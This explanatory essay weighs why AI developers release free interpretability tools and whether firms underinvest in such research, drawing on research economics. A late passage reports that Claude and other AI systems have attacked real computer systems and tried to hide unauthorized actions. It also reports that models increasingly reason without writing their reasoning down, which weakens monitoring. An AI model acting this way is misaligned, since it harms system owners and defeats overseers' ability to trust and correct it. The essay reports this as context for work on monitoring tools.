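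Both interpretations put too much weight on the choice of model. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the library on Claude without Claude's weights, and Fellows mostly work with open models anyway. Gemma and Llama were also open to inspection long before the library existed, which weakens the cynical interpretation.

Still, a developer motivated by safety should most want outsiders to study the models that pose the most risk, and Claude is among the most capable in the world. Anthropic could let outsiders trace Claude's computations on Anthropic's servers without releasing the weights. They would see which features influenced an answer, much as visitors to Neuronpedia can for Gemma. Anthropic has published examples of Claude's attribution graphs but doesn't seem to offer the public a way to make new ones.

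Anthropic could defend withholding detailed access to Claude on safety grounds. Such access might help rivals copy Claude, and Anthropic has long argued that the world is better off if developers who care about safety are among the leaders. On that view, protecting Claude's commercial lead also makes AI safer.

The argument that whatever helps Anthropic compete also helps safety may be right, but it makes the safety motive almost impossible to test, because that motive could then explain releasing a tool, withholding it or charging for it. Safety and self-interest can be told apart only where they would lead to different choices, so the useful cases are those where openness would harm Anthropic's interests and mainly help other people.

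Maintenance may soon provide such a case. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that should help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Lindsey was one of the two mentors for the circuit-tracing library, which came out of the older programme.

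If Anthropic keeps the library working with new models even though its own researchers rely on it less, that would be evidence for the safety motive. If it stops maintaining the library, the evidence would be less clear, because a company that cared only about safety might also move its engineers to more urgent work, especially if EleutherAI or Neuronpedia could take over the maintenance.

Releases have continued so far. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts a model's activations into clusters, fits a separate lens to each, and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor results. The project, part of the Fellows programme, released code and ready-made lenses, with a demo on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. But the lens is a current interest of Anthropic's, so the release doesn't yet show what the company does with tools it has outgrown.

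### Releasing the same tool anonymously

One way to separate some of these motives more cleanly is to imagine that a company may release a tool only if nobody ever learns who made it. The files, licence and website stay the same, but the company and its researchers can never take credit.

If a company released a tool anonymously, it would gain no public reputation or goodwill with regulators. The release wouldn't help with hiring either, because applicants wouldn't know who made the tool and staff couldn't list it on their CVs. The company would still get most of the benefit of outside research, since it could read the results like anyone else. It would keep only part of the benefit of setting a standard. A suite for Gemma would draw researchers to Gemma whoever made it, but Anthropic would lose the prestige of having invented a popular method, though it would still know the method best.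 The safety motive would remain, because a tool protects people equally well without a name on it.

In the invented base case, hiring, reputation and goodwill make up $550,000 of the company's $1 million in gains. An anonymous release would lose those benefits, leaving $450,000 in gains against $650,000 in costs, so the company would choose it only if V were more than $200,000.

A refusal would therefore show that the company needed the credit to make the release worthwhile, but not that its safety motive was fake. V might be $150,000, a real sacrifice but not a big enough one. Agreement wouldn't prove a safety motive either. If standard-setting and outside research were worth $350,000 each, a company with no interest in safety would still come out $50,000 ahead.

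The experiment also has a flaw, which is that anonymity would make the tool less useful for safety. People trust a suite of SAEs partly because they know a competent team made it, and many would hesitate to download large files from a stranger. A company that cared only about safety would therefore have a reason to want its name on the tool. This could be fixed if a trusted organisation such as Neuronpedia checked the tool and vouched for its quality without revealing the source. A company that still refused to release it anonymously would find the refusal harder to explain.

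The answer could also differ within a company. Researchers who care deeply about safety might still object to losing a year's worth of credit, since their next job may depend on it. Their managers, who get little personal credit anyway, might mind less, but that would not show that the managers cared more about safety.

### Whether motives matter if the tool is useful

Many researchers would consider a developer's motives irrelevant, because a feature dictionary works the same way whether its makers wanted to prevent a catastrophe or sell cloud computing, and anyone can test it. For a person deciding whether to use a tool today, this is right. Test results such as those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matter far more to a user than Google's motives. The paper describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of four leading types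 of sparse autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

A developer's motive matters to people whose plans depend on tools that haven't been released yet. A doctoral student may spend four years on a project, and a course like ARENA has to choose which models to teach. They need to know whether the developer will release a suite of tools for its next model, and that depends on why it made the last suite.

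Existing suites are fairly likely to stay available. In August 2026 Google's developer documentation still offered both versions of Gemma Scope, including the one for the older Gemma 2 models. Developers are less certain to keep releasing new suites. The Gemma 4 SAEs on Neuronpedia come from Decode Research, not Google.

Google's lack of a suite for Gemma 4 counts slightly against promotion as the main motive, because a company that mainly wanted to promote Gemma would have had as much reason to make one for Gemma 4 as for Gemma 3. Researchers who mainly wanted to help might reasonably leave the job to Decode once Decode was doing it, and turn to problems that nobody else was working on. This also suggests that the supply of free tools depends heavily on what a few researchers currently find worthwhile. The team's recent papers are a better guide to that than the company's announcements.

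## What the releases show about underinvestment

If the supply of free tools depends on what a few researchers find worthwhile, companies may be making fewer of them than the world could use. A company underinvests when it spends less on research than would be best for society because it counts only its own return. The releases seem to be evidence both against and for underinvestment in interpretability, since companies are evidently willing to pay for this research but also let other people have some of the benefits for free.

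### Why firms may fund too little research

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the standard argument that firms underinvest in research. A firm pays the whole cost of a research project, but others can use much of what it learns. Unless the firm can charge them, it will turn down some projects whose total benefit to everyone exceeds their cost. In Bostrom's summary, basic ideas are public goods, so a firm needs some market power to capture the value of the ideas it originates.

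Suppose that a new way to detect deception in language models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $3 million. Together they would save $15 million, so the research is worth doing. But no single company will pay $10 million to save $3 million. They could share the cost, but each would prefer the other four to pay. The gap between the total benefit and what any one company saves is even larger if the method also protects people who never buy anything from these companies.

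Ideas are hard to sell because, as Arrow pointed out, buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Nelson thought that companies active in many fields would fund more basic research than others because they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result. By that reasoning, Google is better placed than most companies to pay for research with unpredictable uses.

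The argument gives a reason to expect a shortfall in investment, but it doesn't establish the size, which depends on how much of the benefit firms capture in practice.

### How companies respond when rivals use their research

Xerox is a famous example of a company that profited too little from its own research. Many of the discoveries made at its Palo Alto research centre in the 1970s helped Apple, Microsoft and 3Com instead, although Xerox earned a good deal from the laser printer, which was closer to its main business.

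In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) looked for the same pattern in 3,807 American manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015. They matched about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' employees with about 1.3 million of the companies' patents. If a company's patent cited one of its own papers, they counted that as internal use. If another company's patent cited the paper, they weighted the citation by how much the two companies' product markets overlapped, so citations from direct competitors counted most.

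They then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for its research spending and patents. They estimated that when a company's internal citations doubled, it went on to publish about 5% more papers, and when rival citations doubled, about 5% fewer. For a company that publishes 20 papers a year, that is one paper more or fewer. A doubling of internal citations was also associated with a market value about 2% higher relative to the company's assets, and a doubling of rival citations with one about 2.5% lower.

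These comparisons could understate the harm from rivals. When a field is booming, a company does more research and its rivals patent more, so the two rise together even if the rivals' use of its research is damaging. To address this, Arora and colleagues used differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the company's own work. On this estimate, a doubling of rival citations was associated with about 10% fewer papers. They still describe their results as associations and don't claim causation.

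Arora and colleagues found that companies tended to have a lower market value when rivals cited their research. If companies publish mainly to attract scientists or impress customers, these citations should benefit them, because they confirm that the work is good. But on average, the harm from helping rivals seems to have outweighed any gain in prestige.

Companies' incentive to do research has also weakened. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a short summary of a study by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), reports that in 1990 patents cited a company's own research about as often as its rivals' research. By 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals' research. The published version of the study concludes that companies will probably devote a smaller share of their research and development to research as they become more sensitive to rivals using their work.

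The distinction between rivals and other outsiders applies well to AI laboratories, although the study did not cover them and patents are a poor guide to who uses an SAE. Companies whose papers had been cited in patents averaged 8.6 outside citations a year, or 3.1 after weighting for overlap between markets. Much of the outside use therefore did the companies little harm. The same is probably true of Gemma Scope, since academics use it and OpenAI can learn little about Gemini from it. An interpretability finding that made training cheaper would help rivals more, and the study suggests that companies would be less willing to fund such work if they expected it to leak.

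Developers could keep the finding secret. That would protect their reason to pay for the research, but everyone else would benefit less from it.

### Two opposite conclusions from the same releases

An optimist might argue as follows.

1. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba pay for interpretability research and give away some of the results.
2. A company pays for research only if it expects to gain more than it spends.
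3. So companies can gain enough from interpretability research even when they give the results away.
4. So companies already fund the interpretability research that is worth doing.

The first premise is true. The second is roughly true, though managers sometimes tolerate a project because their researchers care about it. The third follows, but only for projects that companies have funded. The argument fails at the last step. A bus company may run a profitable route to the airport and still leave a village with no bus, even if the villagers would gain more from one than it would cost, and nobody could discover this by studying the airport route.

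A pessimist can start from the same releases.

1. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba give away interpretability tools.
2. A company gives away only what it can't sell.
3. A company spends too little on research whose results it can't sell.
4. So companies spend too little on interpretability.

The second premise is false here. IBM gave away Eclipse to sell other things to its users, and Goodfire charged for access to the same SAEs that it let people download.

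The third premise is also doubtful, because a company can profit from research without selling it. A bakery can't sell its knowledge of the hot spots in its own oven, but it still has good reason to find them. Similarly, an AI company has good reason to do interpretability research that helps it fix its own models.

Even if a company ignores benefits to other people, more spending is worthwhile only if the next project is worth its cost. Google's interpretability team decided in 2025 that researchers had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. If the team was right, some of the money spent on SAEs would have done more good elsewhere, perhaps in another part of interpretability. This could be true even if the field as a whole has too little money.

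### Which projects a company will fund

Both arguments go wrong by treating the funded projects as if they were all the projects. A better approach is to ask what a company would do with any given proposal. Leaving aside any purely altruistic motive, it should fund the research if

$$U + \max(N, 0) > K$$

U is what the company would gain by using the results itself, and K is the cost of the research. N is what the company would gain by releasing the results, minus the costs and risks set out earlier. The company can always keep the results private, so a negative N counts as zero.

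Society should want the project if its value to everyone, including the company, is greater than K. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. The social value column assumes the company releases the results.

| Project | Cost | Internal use | Net gain from release | Social value | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication study | 10 | 4 | 3 | 30 | Don't fund |
| Feature dictionary | 10 | 4 | 8 | 30 | Fund and release |
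| Training method | 10 | 12 | −5 | 30 | Fund and keep private |
| Showpiece | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 | Fund and release |

The replication study would check whether several well-known results hold up. It would cost the company 10 and bring in only 7, with 4 from internal use and 3 from attracting recruits and users, so the company turns it down and society loses a net benefit of 20. The feature dictionary has the same cost, internal value and value to society. But it attracts more recruits and users, so it brings in 4 + 8 = 12, and the company goes ahead.

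If releases brought companies no benefit, neither project would get funding, because internal use alone is worth only 4. Gains from release therefore reduce underinvestment, but unevenly, because they favour research that outsiders will notice and that suits the company's plans. Few people choose an employer because it replicated someone else's experiment, even if the replication would have saved the field years of work. SAEs for models with random weights, which Heap and colleagues had to train themselves, are also useful but would do little for a company's image.

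The training method pays for itself through internal use, but society gets much less than 30 because the company keeps it private. A law requiring companies to release all their research wouldn't necessarily help, because the method would then bring in 12 − 5 = 7 and the company would no longer develop it. Bostrom similarly distinguishes a general rule in favour of openness, which could reduce spending on research, from one developer's own decision to be more open, which doesn't weaken other developers' incentives in the same way.

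The showpiece is a project that, from society's point of view, the company should not have funded. This can happen because a company can gain from a release at other people's expense. If an impressive suite persuades a researcher to join Google instead of Anthropic, Google will count the whole gain, but society may gain very little because Anthropic loses that researcher.

An outsider who looked only at public releases would see the feature dictionary and the showpiece. The training method would be hidden, and people outside the company might never hear of the replication study. So even with a perfect count of released tools and an accurate estimate of how useful each one was, an outsider could infer very little about whether companies spend enough. Lists of rejected proposals would be much more informative. A charity or government agency could get something close to those lists by asking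 company researchers which projects they would start with another $10 million, and why their employers had not paid for them.

### How much effort goes into interpretability

Another approach is to measure what companies spend and ask whether it looks like enough. The first Gemma Scope is the best place to start, because a common rule of thumb makes it possible to check the two figures that Lieberum and colleagues gave for its computing. One was about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the work of a larger model that helped to teach it. The other, from their technical paper, was over 20% of GPT-3's. The rule is:

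$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

At six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, about 300 billion tokens) took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and training Gemma 2 9B (about 9.2 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens) took about 4.4 × 10²³. Fifteen percent of the Gemma figure is 6.6 × 10²², or 21% of the GPT-3 figure, so the two statements agree. The same rule also gives roughly 6 × 10²² for the SAEs listed in the paper, with about five versions of each.

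Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest training runs of 2025 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by outside estimates.

| Compared with | Training operations | Gemma Scope as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 4.4 × 10²³ | 15% |
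| The AI Act's threshold | 10²⁵ | 0.7% |
| A very large run in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.013% |

The same suite can make a company sound generous or stingy, depending on whether someone quotes the first row or the last.

The paper also gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the computing cost in dollars. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, an older design, could process 4,096 activations for one of the larger SAEs in 45 milliseconds, or about 64 trillion useful operations per second per chip. At that speed, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days for the whole suite. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, that would cost about $570,000, which is almost certainly less than a year's pay for the people who built the suite.

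So Google was probably short of skilled people rather than computing, while a small university group could easily have the opposite problem. Such a group would need storage and fast disks as well as processors. The activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, more than a hundred ordinary laptops could hold. Training a single SAE without stalling also required reading that data from disk at more than a gibibyte a second.

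Developers publish much less about staff and money. None of them seems to have released a budget for interpretability, and the available figures for 2025 and 2026 measure different things. Eight people signed the Google team's December 2025 strategy post, so the team had at least eight members. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, but that has to pay for the whole company, including sales and offices. At the current stipend and computing allowance, Anthropic's 200 or so Fellows would have cost about $25 million, but many of them worked on other kinds of safety research.

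Even a complete set of accounts wouldn't settle whether companies underinvest. Spending is at the best level when another dollar would bring society just one more dollar of benefit, and accounts show only the spending. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on interpretability out of a $10 billion research budget. That is only 0.2%, but it could be the right amount if nobody has any more good ideas or there is nobody left to hire. Another company might spend $200 million and still be spending too little if the next $10 million would produce $30 million of benefit to society.

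Accounts of investment in interpretability can also differ because companies classify the same work differently. If a researcher moves from studying features to building a monitor that reads a model's activations, one company might count the new job as interpretability and another as product safety.

### Whether free tools draw in or displace other research

A company's free tools could increase or reduce the amount of research other people do. They might make research cheaper, so that more people take it up, or less rewarding, for example by leaving a startup with nothing to sell.

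*Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models how free innovation could discourage commercial innovation. In the model, some inventors seek profit and others are philanthropists who give their designs away. A profit-seeking inventor has a monopoly on the new product and sells it for more than it costs to make. Anyone can make a product from a free design, so competition brings its price down to cost. Customers buy more of the cheaper product and have less money left for the others. If patented products sell for 50% above cost, the model implies that people buy about 3.4 times as many units of a product with a free design as of a patented one. This shift in spending lowers profits, so fewer people try to invent things for money.

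Free inventions always speed up growth at first, because the free products appear immediately. Any harm to growth comes later, as the commercial inventions that were never made begin to outnumber the free ones. In Saint-Paul's calculations, long-run growth falls whenever patented products sell for less than about 70% above cost. If the markup is higher, free inventions can increase long-run growth too.

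Some of the model's assumptions favor the philanthropists. Saint-Paul treats their inventions as "manna from heaven", which take up nobody's time, and assumes that free products suit customers as well as commercial ones do. In reality, an inventor who doesn't need customers may design for personal taste, may copy something another inventor was selling and give it away, and could have been doing other useful work. All three problems have parallels in interpretability. For example, Google's dictionaries suit people who want to study Gemma, and the researchers who built them could have spent the time on something else.

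But the main mechanism requires a seller who loses sales to the free product, and until recently hardly anyone was selling interpretability. Companies paid for most of it to use themselves or give away, and charities and universities paid for much of the rest. Google's SAEs for Gemma could not take many customers from Goodfire's interface, because that interface served Llama. Bostrom, who discusses the model, still thinks a philanthropist would plausibly speed up progress more by being open, at least with theoretical work or better research processes rather than products that compete directly with commercial ones. Gemma Scope is more like laboratory equipment than a finished product.

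The evidence so far suggests that free tools lead to more research than they displace. Chopra's study of fine-tuning, for example, used SAEs that Google had already trained. Anthropic's Jacobian lens prompted further work within months of its release. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version that incorporates an idea from the R-lens, a variant published on the forum LessWrong.

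The releases have probably also displaced some outside work. If Google had made a suite for Gemma 4, David Chanin might not have trained SAEs for it. The earlier suites may have kept outsiders from making their own, but that isn't much of a loss if the outsiders spent the time on something more original.

The risk Saint-Paul describes will grow as interpretability becomes a business. If Google gave away a monitoring service that worked on any company's models, investors might be less willing to fund a startup building one. Customers would benefit at first, but if Google later lost interest, as it did with SAEs, there might be no startup left to take over.

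### Anthropic's new priorities and the value of internal use

Internal use appears to be rising quickly at Anthropic. In the December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey gives several reasons for the team's turn to nearer-term safety work, including that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company that can no longer rely on reading what its model writes has a greater need for tools that read the model's activations.

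Anthropic also needs to explain incidents. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators often have to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the interpretability team has put a lot of effort into these investigations. OpenAI brought in Goodfire to study its models, which suggests that it has similar needs.

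In the earlier example, the value of internal use might rise from 4 to 11. A project that costs 10 would then go ahead even if releasing the results brought the company nothing. The gap between what companies fund and what society needs is probably shrinking for this kind of research.

The underinvestment gap won't close completely, because a company counts only the harm it would suffer itself. Suppose a monitor would reduce the chance of a serious incident by 10 percentage points, and the incident would cost the company $100 million and other people $900 million. The monitor is worth $10 million to the company and $100 million to everyone together. If it costs $30 million, the company won't build it, however useful its own staff would find it. Fines and lawsuits would change the decision if they made the company pay for enough of the damage. Customers who refused to buy from a company with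 a bad safety record would also change it.

More internal use could also mean fewer releases. Anthropic would probably not release a monitor built for Claude. Rebuilding the method for an open-weight model takes extra work, and the people able to do it would have more urgent jobs. Outsiders might see fewer new tools even as companies spent more on interpretability.

The shift helps research on monitoring a company's own models, finding the causes of their faults, and understanding how training affects their behaviour in new situations, which developers want to predict before they train the next model. It helps much less with building tools to study competitors' models or carefully checking old results that no product depends on.

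The older goal of fully understanding how a model works is the most important case. Its benefits may be many years away and would go to everyone, and Nelson and Arrow expected firms to neglect such research. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that manufacturing companies did more research if their patents cited the companies' own papers from about the previous five years, but not if the patents cited older ones. Managers seem to fund research that has recently proved useful.

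Anthropic's team still does basic science, including research on how models think and generalise. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly, with experiments to measure progress. The team also says it chooses problems it can work on better than others can. That leaves room for outsiders to take on the long-term work, if somebody pays them.

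Two leading corporate teams have reduced their work on the same long-term goal in about two years. This could be underinvestment, or it could be good judgment, because Google's own tests of SAEs had been disappointing, and even a company that cared only about the public would stop funding an approach that wasn't working. If full understanding is still achievable but too slow to interest a company, a public funder should pay for it, but if the approach has failed, public money would only prolong the mistake. The researchers who left the work are in the best position to judge which is true, so a funder should ask them before spending anything.
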